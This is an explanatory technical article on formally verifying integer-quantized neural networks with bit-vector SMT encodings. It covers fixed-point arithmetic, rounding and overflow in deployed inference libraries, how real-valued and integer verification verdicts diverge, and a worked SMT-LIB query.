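# Bit-vector and fixed-point SMT verification of integer-quantized neural networks

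## Integer-quantized networks and what it means to verify them

An integer-quantized neural network stores its weights and neuron values as small integers, often of 8 bits or fewer, and computes with integer operations. Engineers usually train a network with 32-bit floating-point numbers and convert it afterwards so that it can run on a phone, a microcontroller or a car's computer. The conversion rounds every weight, and the converted network rounds again at each layer, so its outputs differ slightly from the original network's, sometimes enough to change a decision.

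Verifying a network means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in some set, or finding an input for which it does not. Most verification tools treat the network as if it used exact real numbers. A smaller group of researchers writes the integer arithmetic, including its rounding, as a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a formula over numbers, bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) or other data has a satisfying assignment.

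### Layers, activations and fixed-point numbers

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the values of the layer before it as its inputs. A neuron multiplies each of its k inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total:

y = ReLU(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(x, 0). The clamped ReLU, which papers write as ReLU-N, also caps the result at N, so it computes min(max(x, 0), N). ReLU6, for example, has a cap of 6. Integer networks tend to use the clamped version, which suits them because a short machine word can only hold values up to some maximum anyway. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the predicted class is the one whose neuron has the largest value.

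Weights are rarely whole numbers, so a machine that computes with integers needs a way to represent fractions. A fixed-point number uses an integer q to represent q/2^F, where F is the number of fractional bits. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) defines a format by its word length of B bits, its F fractional bits, a rule for rounding, and a rule for results outside the representable range. The representable numbers are q/2^F for integers q from −2^(B−1) to 2^(B−1) − 1. With B = 8 and F = 3, the format covers the numbers from −16 to 15.875 in steps of one eighth.

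*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song et al., 2021) uses this format to encode +3.25. Multiplying by 8 gives 26, which is 00011010 in binary. The first five bits hold the sign and the whole part, 3, and the last three hold the remaining two eighths. Negative numbers use two's complement, in which the leading bit counts as −128 instead of +128. The number −3.25 becomes −26, or 11100110, because −128 + 64 + 32 + 4 + 2 = −26. With this encoding, one adder circuit can handle both signs. For example, adding the two patterns as plain binary numbers gives 256, whose low eight bits are all zero, the correct result for 3.25 − 3.25.

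Fixed-point arithmetic loses precision in multiplication. The product of two numbers with F fractional bits has 2F fractional bits. For example, to compute 3.25 × 0.375 with F = 3, the hardware multiplies the integers 26 and 3. Their product, 78, represents 78/64 = 1.21875. To return to three fractional bits, the hardware shifts 78 right by three places and drops the remainder, which leaves 9, or 1.125. A real device first adds all the products for a neuron in a wider register, the accumulator, and then scales the sum back once, a step called requantization. Devices differ in how they round during requantization and how they handle out-of-range values.

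Fixed point is the simplest of the integer formats in use. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes a more general scheme, which Google adopted in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on small devices. In this scheme, an integer q represents the real number S(q − Z), where each array of weights or neuron values has its own scale S and zero-point Z. Setting Z = 0 and S = 2^(−F) gives the fixed-point format. Layers take 8-bit inputs, accumulate products in 32 bits and produce 8-bit outputs.

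Developers accept this loss of precision for practical reasons. Jacob and colleagues cite limited memory, the need for quick responses, and processors such as the Qualcomm Hexagon that support only integer arithmetic. According to Google's *Post-training quantization* guide, quantization makes a model four times smaller, as expected when 8 bits replace 32, and at least three times faster. People's safety depends on some of the devices that run quantized networks. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, cite Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0 as a computer designed to run 8-bit networks.

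### The verification question and its dual

A verification question has three parts: the network f, a condition φ on its inputs and a condition ψ on its outputs. The claim to check is that every input satisfying φ gives an output satisfying ψ:

for every x: φ(x) ⟹ ψ(f(x))

The conditions can be almost anything expressible in the solver's language. For a controller, φ might describe a range of sensor readings and ψ the safe commands. The statement can also involve two copies of one network, for instance to require that two students who differ only in gender receive predicted grades at most β points apart.

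Researchers most often check local robustness. Suppose a network assigns an input a, such as a photograph, to class c. The network is locally robust at a if it also assigns every input within a distance ε of a to class c. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so φ(x) holds when each pixel of x differs from the corresponding pixel of a by at most ε. The condition ψ holds when the output for class c is at least as large as every other output. An input that satisfies φ but violates ψ is an adversarial attack.

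Testing can settle such a question only for very small inputs. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and if each may go up or down by one grey level, there are up to 3^784 images to try, a number with 375 digits. Because this number is finite, exhaustive search could in principle always answer the question for an integer network.

Solvers look for satisfying assignments, whereas the question above is about all inputs. Verifiers therefore turn it round and search for a counterexample, which is the dual question:

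is there an x with φ(x), y = f(x) and not ψ(y)?

The middle part is the network, written out neuron by neuron. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which defines the common language of SMT solvers, specifies three possible replies. "Sat" means that the solver has found a satisfying assignment, so the property is false, and the user can ask for the values of the variables and read off the offending input. "Unsat" means that no satisfying assignment exists, which proves that the property holds for every input that φ allows. This often confuses newcomers, because "unsat" sounds like a failure. "Unknown" means that the search ended without a result, perhaps because it ran out of resources.

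A timeout counts as "unknown" because the user stopped the solver before it reached an answer, so the property may be true or false. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) score the field's annual contest accordingly. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150. Timeouts are hard to avoid altogether. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete for fixed-precision integer networks with linear conditions, as it is over the rational numbers, and no known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

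Given enough time and memory, a complete method either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. Many faster methods are incomplete. Some compute an outer estimate of the outputs that the network can reach. If the whole estimate satisfies ψ, the property holds, but if part of it does not, the violation may come from an output that no input produces. Others search for attacks by following the network's gradient, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, compared such a gradient search with their own complete method on a small digit classifier. At 7 bits the search missed existing attacks on 1.6% of the images, and at 10 bits it missed none.

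### Why real arithmetic is the wrong model

The formula φ(x) ⟹ ψ(f(x)) is ambiguous unless we specify how the machine computes f. Henzinger and colleagues interpret the same network over the real numbers, in 32-bit floating point and in k-bit fixed point. Proving a property under one interpretation does not establish it under another. Most tools use the real-valued interpretation because it allows efficient methods from linear programming, and their users assume that floating-point rounding is too small to matter.

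That assumption is unreliable even for floating point. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and behave differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The competition has faced milder cases of the same problem. Ladner and colleagues put a counterexample in a separate class if it violates the output condition only up to a tolerance of 0.0001 when they run the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a new version of the language for posing questions to network verifiers, requires a declared number type for each input and output, such as a 32-bit float or a 32-bit integer, which the previous version had no way to state.

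With short integers the gap is far wider than 0.0001, and one can see it with pencil and paper. Sena and colleagues give a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

Suppose the output must be at least 2.7 and the input is (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic, the first neuron gives 1.498 − 1.494 = 0.004 and the second gives 0.749 + 1.992 = 2.741. The sum is 2.745, so the requirement holds.

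With 6 fractional bits, the network stores every value as a whole number of sixty-fourths. The inputs are 47.936 and 31.872 sixty-fourths, which truncation reduces to 47 and 31. The first neuron computes 2·47 − 3·31 = 1 and the second computes 47 + 4·31 = 171. Their sum is 172 sixty-fourths, or 2.6875, which violates the property. (Sena and colleagues print 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64 and is probably a mistake.) The weights are whole numbers, so the multiplications are exact and all of the error comes from storing the inputs. Truncation lowered x₂ by about 0.014, and the second neuron multiplied that error by four.

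If the device rounds its inputs to the nearest sixty-fourth instead, it stores 48 and 32. The first neuron gives 2·48 − 3·32 = 0, the second gives 48 + 4·32 = 176, and 176/64 is 2.75, which passes. So the same network with the same word length can pass or fail depending on how the device rounds its two inputs. Rounding can also make a network pass a requirement that its real-valued version fails. If the requirement were 2.75, the real-valued network would fail it and the network with rounded inputs would meet it exactly.

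Even the threshold must be rounded carefully. In sixty-fourths, 2.7 is 172.8. Truncating that constant to 172 makes the output of 172 satisfy the condition, so the formula no longer captures the violation, even though the device's output is still below 2.7. Sena and colleagues warn in a footnote that the constants in a specification must not be rounded in a way that breaks the condition.

### How often the real-valued verdict misled

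Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often the verdicts for a trained network differed between its real-valued and integer versions. Their classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had 890 neurons, counting the 784 input pixels. They trained it in floating point and converted it to word lengths from 6 to 10 bits, keeping the input pixels at 8 bits. They checked local robustness on 300 test images, with ε = 1 for the first 200 and ε = 2 for the rest. They used Reluplex, a complete solver for ReLU networks over the real numbers, for the real-valued network and their own bit-precise method for each integer network. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 for the comparison.

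| Word length | Real network robust, integer network attackable | Real network attackable, integer network robust | Accuracy of the integer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 bits | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% |
| 8 bits | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% |
| 9 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% |

The first column of percentages shows the dangerous error, in which the real-valued network is proved robust but the quantized network on the device is not. At 6 bits, this error occurs on 61 of the 244 images and the opposite error on 8. At 10 bits, each error occurs on one image.

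The 25% figure probably overstates the problem. Giacobbe and colleagues appear to count an image as attackable if the network misclassifies it even without any perturbation. The 6-bit network misclassified about 65 of the 244 images and was attackable on about 74, so an attacker could flip only about nine that it had classified correctly. At least 52 of the 61 misleading proofs would then concern images the network already got wrong, errors that an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed. The 7-bit result is more troubling because that network is reasonably accurate, and by the same arithmetic up to 13 of its 16 misleading proofs could concern correctly classified images that an attacker could flip.

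Even on images where both the real network and the 10-bit network were attackable, 20% of the attacks found for the real network failed on the 10-bit one. This figure is rough, since it represents about four images out of twenty.

These rates all come from one small network, one dataset and very small perturbations, and the 56 images that dropped out may well have been harder than the others. Sena and colleagues expect larger discrepancies in larger networks, where rounding errors build up over more computation steps, but the 2020 figures cannot confirm that. Measuring how often real-valued verdicts mislead for a network of another size or design requires a new comparison with that network's own integer arithmetic.

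## Rounding, saturation and overflow in deployed integer inference

To write a network's integer arithmetic as a formula, one must know exactly what the device computes. Google's TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) and Arm's microcontroller library CMSIS-NN both broadly follow the scheme of Jacob and colleagues, but versions of the code differ in how they round.

### One neuron, step by step

In this scheme a stored integer q represents the real number S(q − Z), so the scale S is the distance between neighbouring representable numbers and the zero-point Z represents 0. Jacob and colleagues require 0 to be exactly representable because many layers pad the borders of an array with zeros.

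Let xⱼ, wⱼ and y now stand for the stored integers of a neuron's inputs, weights and output, and b for its stored bias. Substituting S(q − Z) for each value in the neuron's weighted sum, with subscripts for the separate scales and zero-points, and solving for y gives

y = Z_y + M · (b + Σⱼ (wⱼ − Z_w)(xⱼ − Z_x)), where M = S_w · S_x / S_y

Take a neuron with two inputs, 1.55 and −0.2, weights 0.8 and −0.5, and bias 0.3. Its exact output is 1.24 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.64. Suppose that S_x = 0.05 and Z_x = 10, that S_w = 0.01 and Z_w = 0, and that S_y = 0.1 and Z_y = 20. The inputs become 41 and 6, and the weights become 80 and −50. The device then works as follows:

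1. It subtracts the input zero-point and multiplies: 80 · 31 = 2480 and −50 · (−4) = 200.
2. It adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator, which gives 2680.
3. It adds the bias. The accumulator counts in steps of S_w · S_x = 0.0005, so a bias of 0.3 is 600, and the total is 3280.
4. It requantizes. Here M = 0.005, and 3280 · 0.005 = 16.4, which rounds to 16.
5. It adds the output zero-point, which gives 36, and clamps the result to the 8-bit range.

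The stored 36 stands for 0.1 · (36 − 20) = 1.6, so requantization has lost 0.04.

M is the only number in the formula that is not an integer, and the device has to multiply by it without floating-point hardware. Jacob and colleagues found that M always lay between 0 and 1 in practice. They write it as M = 2^(−n) · M₀, with M₀ at least 0.5 and below 1, and store the integer nearest to 2^31 · M₀. In the example, 0.005 = 0.64 · 2^(−7), so the stored multiplier is 1,374,389,535 and n is 7. Multiplying by that integer and dividing by 2^38 is almost exactly the same as multiplying by 0.005. Because M₀ is at least 0.5, the stored integer is at least 2^30 and has at least 30 bits of precision.

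The bias gets 32 bits, while the weights get only 8, because a convolutional layer adds the same bias to many outputs. A rounding error in the bias therefore shifts all of them in the same direction, whereas errors in individual weights tend to cancel. The 32-bit biases take little memory because a network has far fewer biases than weights.

The clamp in the final step often applies the activation function as well. To apply a ReLU, the device raises the clamp's lower limit to Z_y, the integer that represents 0. A cap such as the 6 in ReLU6 becomes an upper limit in the same way. Jacob and colleagues report that training tends to spread a layer's outputs over the whole range from 0 to 255, so clamping to the 8-bit limits already has the same effect as the activation function.

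Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* keeps this structure but changes some details. Values are signed, from −128 to 127. Weights lie between −127 and 127 and always have a zero-point of 0, so the device doesn't have to compute a sum over the inputs for each new input. Each output channel of a convolution can have its own weight scale and therefore its own M, which Google credits with large improvements in accuracy.

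### Three ways to round

Truncation drops the fractional part, which moves a number towards zero. Rounding a number a down, written ⌊a⌋, gives the largest integer not above a. Rounding to nearest gives the closest integer and needs a rule for ties, the numbers exactly halfway between two integers. Ties may be rounded up or away from zero, among other choices.

| Exact value | Truncation | Rounding down | Nearest, ties upward | Nearest, ties away from zero |
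|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.75 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1.25 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Rounding down takes the least computation in two's complement hardware. An arithmetic right shift by n places, which fills the vacated bits with copies of the sign bit, divides by 2^n and rounds down, even for negative numbers. Adding 2^(n−1), half the divisor, before the shift rounds to the nearest integer instead, with ties rounded up.

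Jacob and colleagues wanted to round ties away from zero, but the rounding shift instruction on Arm processors rounds them upward. In their example, −12 divided by 2³ is −1.5, which the instruction rounds to −1 instead of −2. Rounding every tie upward slightly raises the outputs on average. They had seen this cause a significant loss of accuracy, so they added corrective steps around the instruction.

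A neuron small enough to check by hand shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has two unsigned 4-bit inputs, x₁ and x₂, each from 0 to 15. Its weights are 3 and −5. It adds a bias of 4, shifts right by two places and clamps the result to the range 0 to 15:

y = clamp(⌊(3x₁ − 5x₂ + 4) / 4⌋, 0, 15)

At the input (8, 1), the sum is 24 − 5 + 4 = 23, and 23/4 is 5.75. Rounding down gives 5, and rounding to nearest gives 6. The two rules lead to different outputs on 45 of the 256 possible inputs. Most of the others have a negative sum, which the clamp turns into 0 under either rule.

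### Where the rounding happens

The result also depends on when the device rounds. Suppose numbers have one fractional bit, so the integer 1 stands for 0.5, and a neuron must compute 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5. Each product is 0.25, which one fractional bit cannot represent. If the device rounds each product down before adding, it gets 0. If it keeps the exact products in a wider accumulator, it gets 0.5, which needs no rounding. This is why the scheme of Jacob and colleagues requantizes only once, after summing all the products.

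Even this single requantization can round twice. Arm processors have an instruction that multiplies two 32-bit integers, divides the product by 2^31 and rounds to nearest. Jacob and colleagues use it to multiply the accumulator by M₀, then shift right by n places and round again. The small neuron divides by 4, so M = 0.25 = 0.5 · 2^(−1) and n = 1. At the input (9, 2), its sum is 27 − 10 + 4 = 21. The first step computes 21 · 0.5 = 10.5 and rounds it to 11. The second step halves 11 to get 5.5 and rounds it to 6. Rounding the exact quotient, 21/4 = 5.25, only once would give 5.

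Rounding twice instead of once changes the small neuron's output on 24 of its 256 inputs. That rate is unusually high because the second step shifts by only one place and lands on a tie half the time. *Issue Replicating TF-Lite Conv2D Quantized Inference Output*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a more typical layer. Its M is about 0.00328, which the device stores as the integer 1,805,112,064 with a shift of eight places. With that shift, the two methods disagree only when the exact result falls within 1/512 of a tie, on the side nearer zero. If results are spread evenly, that happens for about one accumulator value in 500 and puts the output off by one.

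### Which rule each library uses

Google's specification defines the ranges, scales and zero-points, but not a rounding rule. Google also accepts that hardware makers may deviate slightly from the specification, so their results are not bit-exact, and promises tests with a tolerance for each operation. Anyone verifying a deployed network therefore has to find the rounding rule in the code.

Google's own code rounds in several ways when it requantizes. Android requantizes in two steps with functions from gemmlowp, the library for which Jacob and colleagues describe rounding ties away from zero. An older version of ruy, a matrix-multiplication library that TensorFlow Lite can use, also rounds twice, but its second step adds half and then does a plain shift, which rounds ties upward.

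Pinitas (2021), in *Simplify quantized multiplier*, replaced the two steps in ruy with one, on the grounds that double rounding seemed unnecessary and complicated implementations. The new function is in a file that Google (2020) had first published the year before. It multiplies the accumulator a by the stored multiplier m in 64 bits, adds half and shifts once:

⌊(a · m + 2^(30+n)) / 2^(31+n)⌋

This rounds to nearest with ties upward, the tie rule that Jacob and colleagues had found harmful. The change probably does little harm here, because exact ties almost disappear when the device rounds only once. In the layer from the forum post, a tie occurs in the second step of the two-step method for about one result in 256. With one step, a tie requires the product a · m to be an odd multiple of 2^38. The stored multiplier m is 2^8 times an odd number, so a would have to be exactly 2^30 or −2^30.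 Ties remain common when the scale is a power of two. With M = 1/4, as in the small neuron, one sum in four is a tie under either method.

A comment in the file warns readers not to treat the function as a bit-exact standard. Even one release of TensorFlow may follow more than one rule. In *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter*, a developer reports testing the reference code in TensorFlow 2.21.0. The script built a tiny network for each operation, searched for inputs on which rounding once and rounding twice give different answers, and compared those answers with the actual output. Element-by-element addition, subtraction and multiplication matched the answers from rounding twice, as did depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. Fully connected layers, ordinary convolution and averaging matched the answers from rounding once.

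The script has a bug that weakens half of this result. In the first rounding step, it rounds negative quotients down, so −1 divided by 2^31 gives −1 instead of 0. The four two-step findings stand because in each case the network's output contradicted the script's one-step formula, which is correct. A one-step finding based on a negative accumulator could be a result of the bug. The developer with the 0.00328 multiplier independently reproduced depthwise convolution exactly but was off by about 1% on ordinary convolution, using the same requantization code for both. That fits a difference in rounding between the two operations, although another error in the convolution code could also explain it.

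CMSIS-NN has changed its arithmetic more thoroughly. The original library, described in *CMSIS-NN* (2018), allowed only power-of-two scaling factors, so it could requantize with a shift alone. Its designers chose this because some of Arm's small processors have no floating-point unit. The shift rounds to nearest by default, and Arm's *CMSIS-NN Version 3.1.0* documents a setting that makes it round down instead.

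Newer functions in Arm's *CMSIS NN* follow TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, Google's version of TensorFlow Lite for the smallest devices. The notes to a later release describe the library as bit-exact with TensorFlow Lite's reference code, but say it follows the microcontroller version where that differs from the ordinary one. The library rounds twice by default. Arm offers a compile-time option to round once instead and warns that this may affect the output. The option applies to the whole library, so it could not reproduce a network in which some operations round once and others twice.

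A verification result for "the 8-bit network" is therefore incomplete without the library, its version and its compiler settings.

### Saturation and wrap-around

A result can also be too large for its register. The device then either saturates, replacing the result with the nearest representable value, or wraps around, keeping only the low bits. A signed 4-bit integer ranges from −8 to 7, so 7 + 1 saturates to 7 and wraps around to −8.

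The result of saturating addition depends on the order in which the terms are added. In signed 4-bit arithmetic, (7 + 1) − 1 saturates to 7 − 1 = 6, while 7 + (1 − 1) gives 7. With wrap-around, the first expression becomes −8 − 1 = −9, which wraps to 7, the same as the second. Wrap-around addition of B-bit numbers is addition modulo 2^B, so every order gives the same result. That result is correct as long as the exact total fits in the range, even if a running total overflows. An SMT encoding can therefore add the terms in any order under wrap-around, but must keep the device's order under saturation.

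In the scheme of Jacob and colleagues, the accumulator uses ordinary integer addition, which wraps around on typical hardware, and the final conversion to 8 bits saturates. The layer does no further addition after this conversion, so saturation does not restrict the order in which the terms are summed.

In practice, a 32-bit accumulator is usually large enough. Under LiteRT's ranges, an input minus its zero-point is at most 255 in magnitude and a weight is at most 127, so a product is at most 32,385. A signed 32-bit register can hold the sum of 66,311 such products, and few neurons have that many inputs. But the bias may be any 32-bit integer, so an extreme bias could cause an overflow.

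The optimized code uses some narrower registers, which overflow more easily. To save time, Jacob and colleagues add products in pairs in a 16-bit register, which holds at most 32,767, before adding each sum to the 32-bit accumulator. If both weights and both inputs were −128, the sum would be 32,768 and overflow the register. Training therefore keeps weights from taking the value −128. A network with weights of −128 could produce different outputs in the optimized code than in simpler code that adds every product directly in 32 bits.

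Requantization can overflow only when it enlarges the accumulator. Google's one-step function in ruy accepts M up to almost 128, but only debug builds check that the result fits in 32 bits. Other builds convert the 64-bit result without checking, which in practice keeps the low 32 bits. The older two-step code first multiplies the accumulator by a power of two in signed 32-bit arithmetic. C++ does not define what happens if that multiplication overflows, so a verifier would have to prove that it never does.

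Accumulator overflow would change the output far more than rounding. At the input (15, 0), the small neuron's sum is 49 and its output is 12. A signed 6-bit accumulator can hold at most 31. If it saturated at 31, the neuron would return 7. With wrap-around, the accumulator would hold 49 − 64 = −15, and the clamp would set the output to 0. The sum ranges from −71 to 49 over all inputs, so a signed 8-bit accumulator is wide enough.

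### Two simplified rules for verification

Researchers who verify integer networks have mostly worked with simpler arithmetic than LiteRT's. Giacobbe and colleagues use one fixed-point format with F fractional bits for the whole network. Their neuron shifts the sum of products first and then adds the bias:

y = clamp(b + ⌊(Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ) / 2^F⌋, 0, 2^F · N)

Here N is the cap of the clamped ReLU. Every intermediate result has enough bits to rule out overflow, so rounding at each layer is the only source of error during the computation.

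Henzinger and colleagues add the bias first and then shift. Each neuron can have its own shift k and its own output width of N bits:

y = clamp(⌊(b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ) / 2^k⌋, 0, 2^N − 1)

Both papers describe rounding that does not match their formulas. Giacobbe and colleagues describe truncation towards zero, but the formula they pass to the solver uses an arithmetic shift, which rounds down, so the results can differ for negative sums. The small neuron's bias of 4 before the shift is equivalent to a bias of 1 after it. At the input (1, 1), the products add up to −2. The arithmetic shift rounds −2/4 to −1, and adding the bias of 1 gives 0. Truncation rounds −2/4 to 0, and adding the bias gives 1. Henzinger and colleagues describe rounding to the nearest value, but their formula rounds down. Anyone reproducing either method should follow the formulas.

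Under rounding down, the order of the bias and the shift matters only if the bias is not a whole number of output steps. Adding a multiple of 2^k before a k-bit shift is the same as adding the corresponding whole number after it. A neuron that adds its bias after the shift can therefore be converted to one that adds it before, by multiplying the bias by 2^F. The reverse is not always possible. If the small neuron has a bias of 6 instead of 4, the sum at (8, 1) is 25 and the output is 6, while the sum at (7, 1) is 22 and the output is 5. Without the bias, both shifted sums are 4, so a bias added afterwards would have to be 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The rule of Henzinger and colleagues is closer to deployed networks, which add a high-precision bias to the accumulator before scaling it.

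Both rules leave out parts of deployed arithmetic. Nearly all of them can be written exactly with the integer operations that solvers support:

| Missing from both rules | Can a formula express it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Zero-points | Yes, by changing the bias and adding a constant before the clamp |
| Multipliers that are not powers of two | Yes, with a 64-bit product for each neuron |
| One rounding to nearest | Yes, by adding half before the shift |
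| Two roundings with ties away from zero | Yes, with a second shift and a test of the sign |
| Overflow of a 32-bit accumulator | Yes, by fixing the width of the sum at 32 bits |
| Layers that add two arrays with different scales | Yes, with additional multipliers |
| Rounding that the manufacturer does not disclose | No, but a formula can allow several results |

Input zero-points require no extra arithmetic if the bias is added before the shift. When Z_w = 0, the sum of wⱼ(xⱼ − Z_x) equals the sum of wⱼxⱼ minus a constant, which can be subtracted from the bias in advance. In the example with inputs 41 and 6, the constant is 10 · (80 − 50) = 300, so the bias drops from 600 to 300 and the total is 80 · 41 − 50 · 6 + 300 = 3280, as before.

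When the scale is a power of two, the bias can account for rounding to nearest in the same way. Raising the small neuron's bias from 4 to 6 adds half the divisor, so ⌊25/4⌋ = 6 gives 5.75 rounded to nearest. The simplified rule of Henzinger and colleagues therefore already covers a device that adds its bias first, scales by a power of two and rounds once with ties upward. The same adjustment does not work with the rule of Giacobbe and colleagues, which adds the bias after rounding.

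Of the omitted operations, rescaling by a general multiplier would add the most to the formula. A shift by a fixed number of places only moves bits, so it adds almost nothing, but multiplying a 32-bit accumulator by a 31-bit constant requires a chain of wide additions for every neuron. Layers that add two arrays need more of these chains. Jacob and colleagues rescale one array to match the other, add them, and then rescale the sum for the output. A network designed with power-of-two scales, as in the original CMSIS-NN, avoids these multiplications.

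When a device's rounding rule is undisclosed, the encoding could let the solver round the exact quotient up or down to an adjacent integer, separately for each neuron. A proof would then hold for every device that rounds to one of those two integers. A counterexample might depend on a combination of choices that no real device makes, so someone would have to run the input on the device to confirm it.

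## Writing a quantized network as a bit-vector formula

SMT solvers accept machine arithmetic in QF_BV, the quantifier-free logic of fixed-width bit-vectors. Its operations closely match processor instructions, so each step of a neuron's computation becomes one short equation. The network becomes a conjunction of these equations, and the verifier adds the conditions on inputs and outputs.

### The operations a neuron needs

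A bit-vector has no sign of its own. The string 1011 stands for 11 as an unsigned number and for −5 in two's complement. The catalogue of SMT-LIB logics by Tinelli and Barrett (2010) lists dozens of operations on such strings, but a neuron needs only a few:

| Operation | Meaning for m-bit vectors | Use in a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| bvmul | Multiplication modulo 2^m | Weight times input |
| bvadd | Addition modulo 2^m | Summing products and bias |
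| sign_extend, zero_extend | Adds copies of the sign bit, or zeros, at the front | Widening a signed or unsigned value to the accumulator's width |
| bvashr | Arithmetic shift right | Scaling the sum back |
| bvslt, bvsle | Signed "less than" and "at most" | Clamping, output conditions |
| bvult, bvule | Unsigned "less than" and "at most" | Conditions on unsigned inputs |
| ite | If-then-else | Clamping |

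Bit-vector addition and multiplication work the same way for signed and unsigned integers. *FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines both operations on unsigned integers and keeps the remainder modulo 2^m, which also gives the correct bits for two's complement. Comparisons need separate signed and unsigned versions because 1011 is greater than 0011 as an unsigned number but less than it as a signed one.

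Both operands of a bit-vector multiplication must have the same width, and the result has that width too. In 8 bits, 100 · 3 gives 300 − 256 = 44, and widening the 44 afterwards does not restore the lost bit. An encoding must therefore widen the weight and the input before multiplying them.

### A layer, equation by equation

Giacobbe and colleagues use three variables for each neuron. Call them s for the sum of products, t for the sum after scaling and adding the bias, and y for the output. Three equations connect them:

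s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

t = b + ashr(s, F)

y = ite(t < 0, 0, ite(t ≥ M, M, t))

The inputs x₁ to xₖ are the outputs of the previous layer. The function ashr shifts s right by F bits, where F is the number of fractional bits. The expression ite(c, p, q) equals p if c is true and q otherwise, so the last equation clamps t between 0 and M. M is the activation function's cap stored as an integer, which equals 2^F · N.

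The formula for a layer joins these equations for all its neurons with "and". Because they are equations rather than assignments, the solver can work from inputs to outputs or start from a forbidden output and determine which values in earlier layers could produce it.

The MNIST classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues has 784 inputs followed by layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons. Encoding its 106 computed neurons takes 318 variables and up to 52,544 products. Each product multiplies a variable by a known weight, and the encoding omits products whose weight is zero.

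The input condition and the negated output condition complete the formula. A satisfying assignment then gives an input that violates the output condition, along with the value of every neuron.

### A complete query in SMT-LIB

The small neuron from the previous section computes 3x₁ − 5x₂ + 4, shifts the result right by two places and clamps it to the range 0 to 15. The claim to verify is that the output is at most 5 whenever x₁ is between 6 and 8 and x₂ is between 1 and 3.

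```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 4))
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 4))
(declare-const s (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const t (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const y (_ BitVec 8))

; condition on the inputs
(assert (and (bvule #x6 x1) (bvule x1 #x8)))
(assert (and (bvule #x1 x2) (bvule x2 #x3)))

; the neuron: sum with bias, shift, clamp
(assert (= s (bvadd (bvmul #x03 ((_ zero_extend 4) x1))
                    (bvmul #xfb ((_ zero_extend 4) x2))
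                    #x04)))
(assert (= t (bvashr s #x02)))
(assert (= y (ite (bvslt t #x00) #x00
             (ite (bvsle #x0f t) #x0f t))))

; negated claim: the output is above 5
(assert (bvslt #x05 y))
(check-sat)
```

The prefix #x marks a hexadecimal constant with four bits per digit. The weight −5 appears as #xfb, which is 251, or 256 − 5. This neuron, unlike the one in Giacobbe and colleagues' formula, adds its bias before the shift, so the bias belongs in the equation for s.

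With only nine possible inputs, one can check the solver's answer by hand:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum s | s / 4 | Output, rounding down | Output, rounding to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 17 | 4.25 | 4 | 4 |
| (6, 2) | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (6, 3) | 7 | 1.75 | 1 | 2 |
| (7, 1) | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (7, 2) | 15 | 3.75 | 3 | 4 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| (8, 1) | 23 | 5.75 | 5 | 6 |
| (8, 2) | 18 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
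| (8, 3) | 13 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |

The arithmetic shift rounds down, no output exceeds 5, and the query is unsatisfiable. The claim is therefore true. To model a device that rounds to the nearest integer, one adds half the divisor before the shift:

```
(assert (= t (bvashr (bvadd s #x02) #x02)))
```

The query is now satisfiable, and the only satisfying input is (8, 1), where the output is 6. Adding an assertion that excludes (8, 1) makes the query unsatisfiable, which confirms that there is no other counterexample.

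The inputs need unsigned comparisons. As a signed 4-bit number, #x8 is −8, and no x₁ is both at least 6 and at most −8. If the query used bvsle for the inputs, no input would meet the condition, and the solver would return "unsat" for any claim, true or false. Running the query once without the negated claim catches this error. The solver should then return "sat", because some input must meet the condition.

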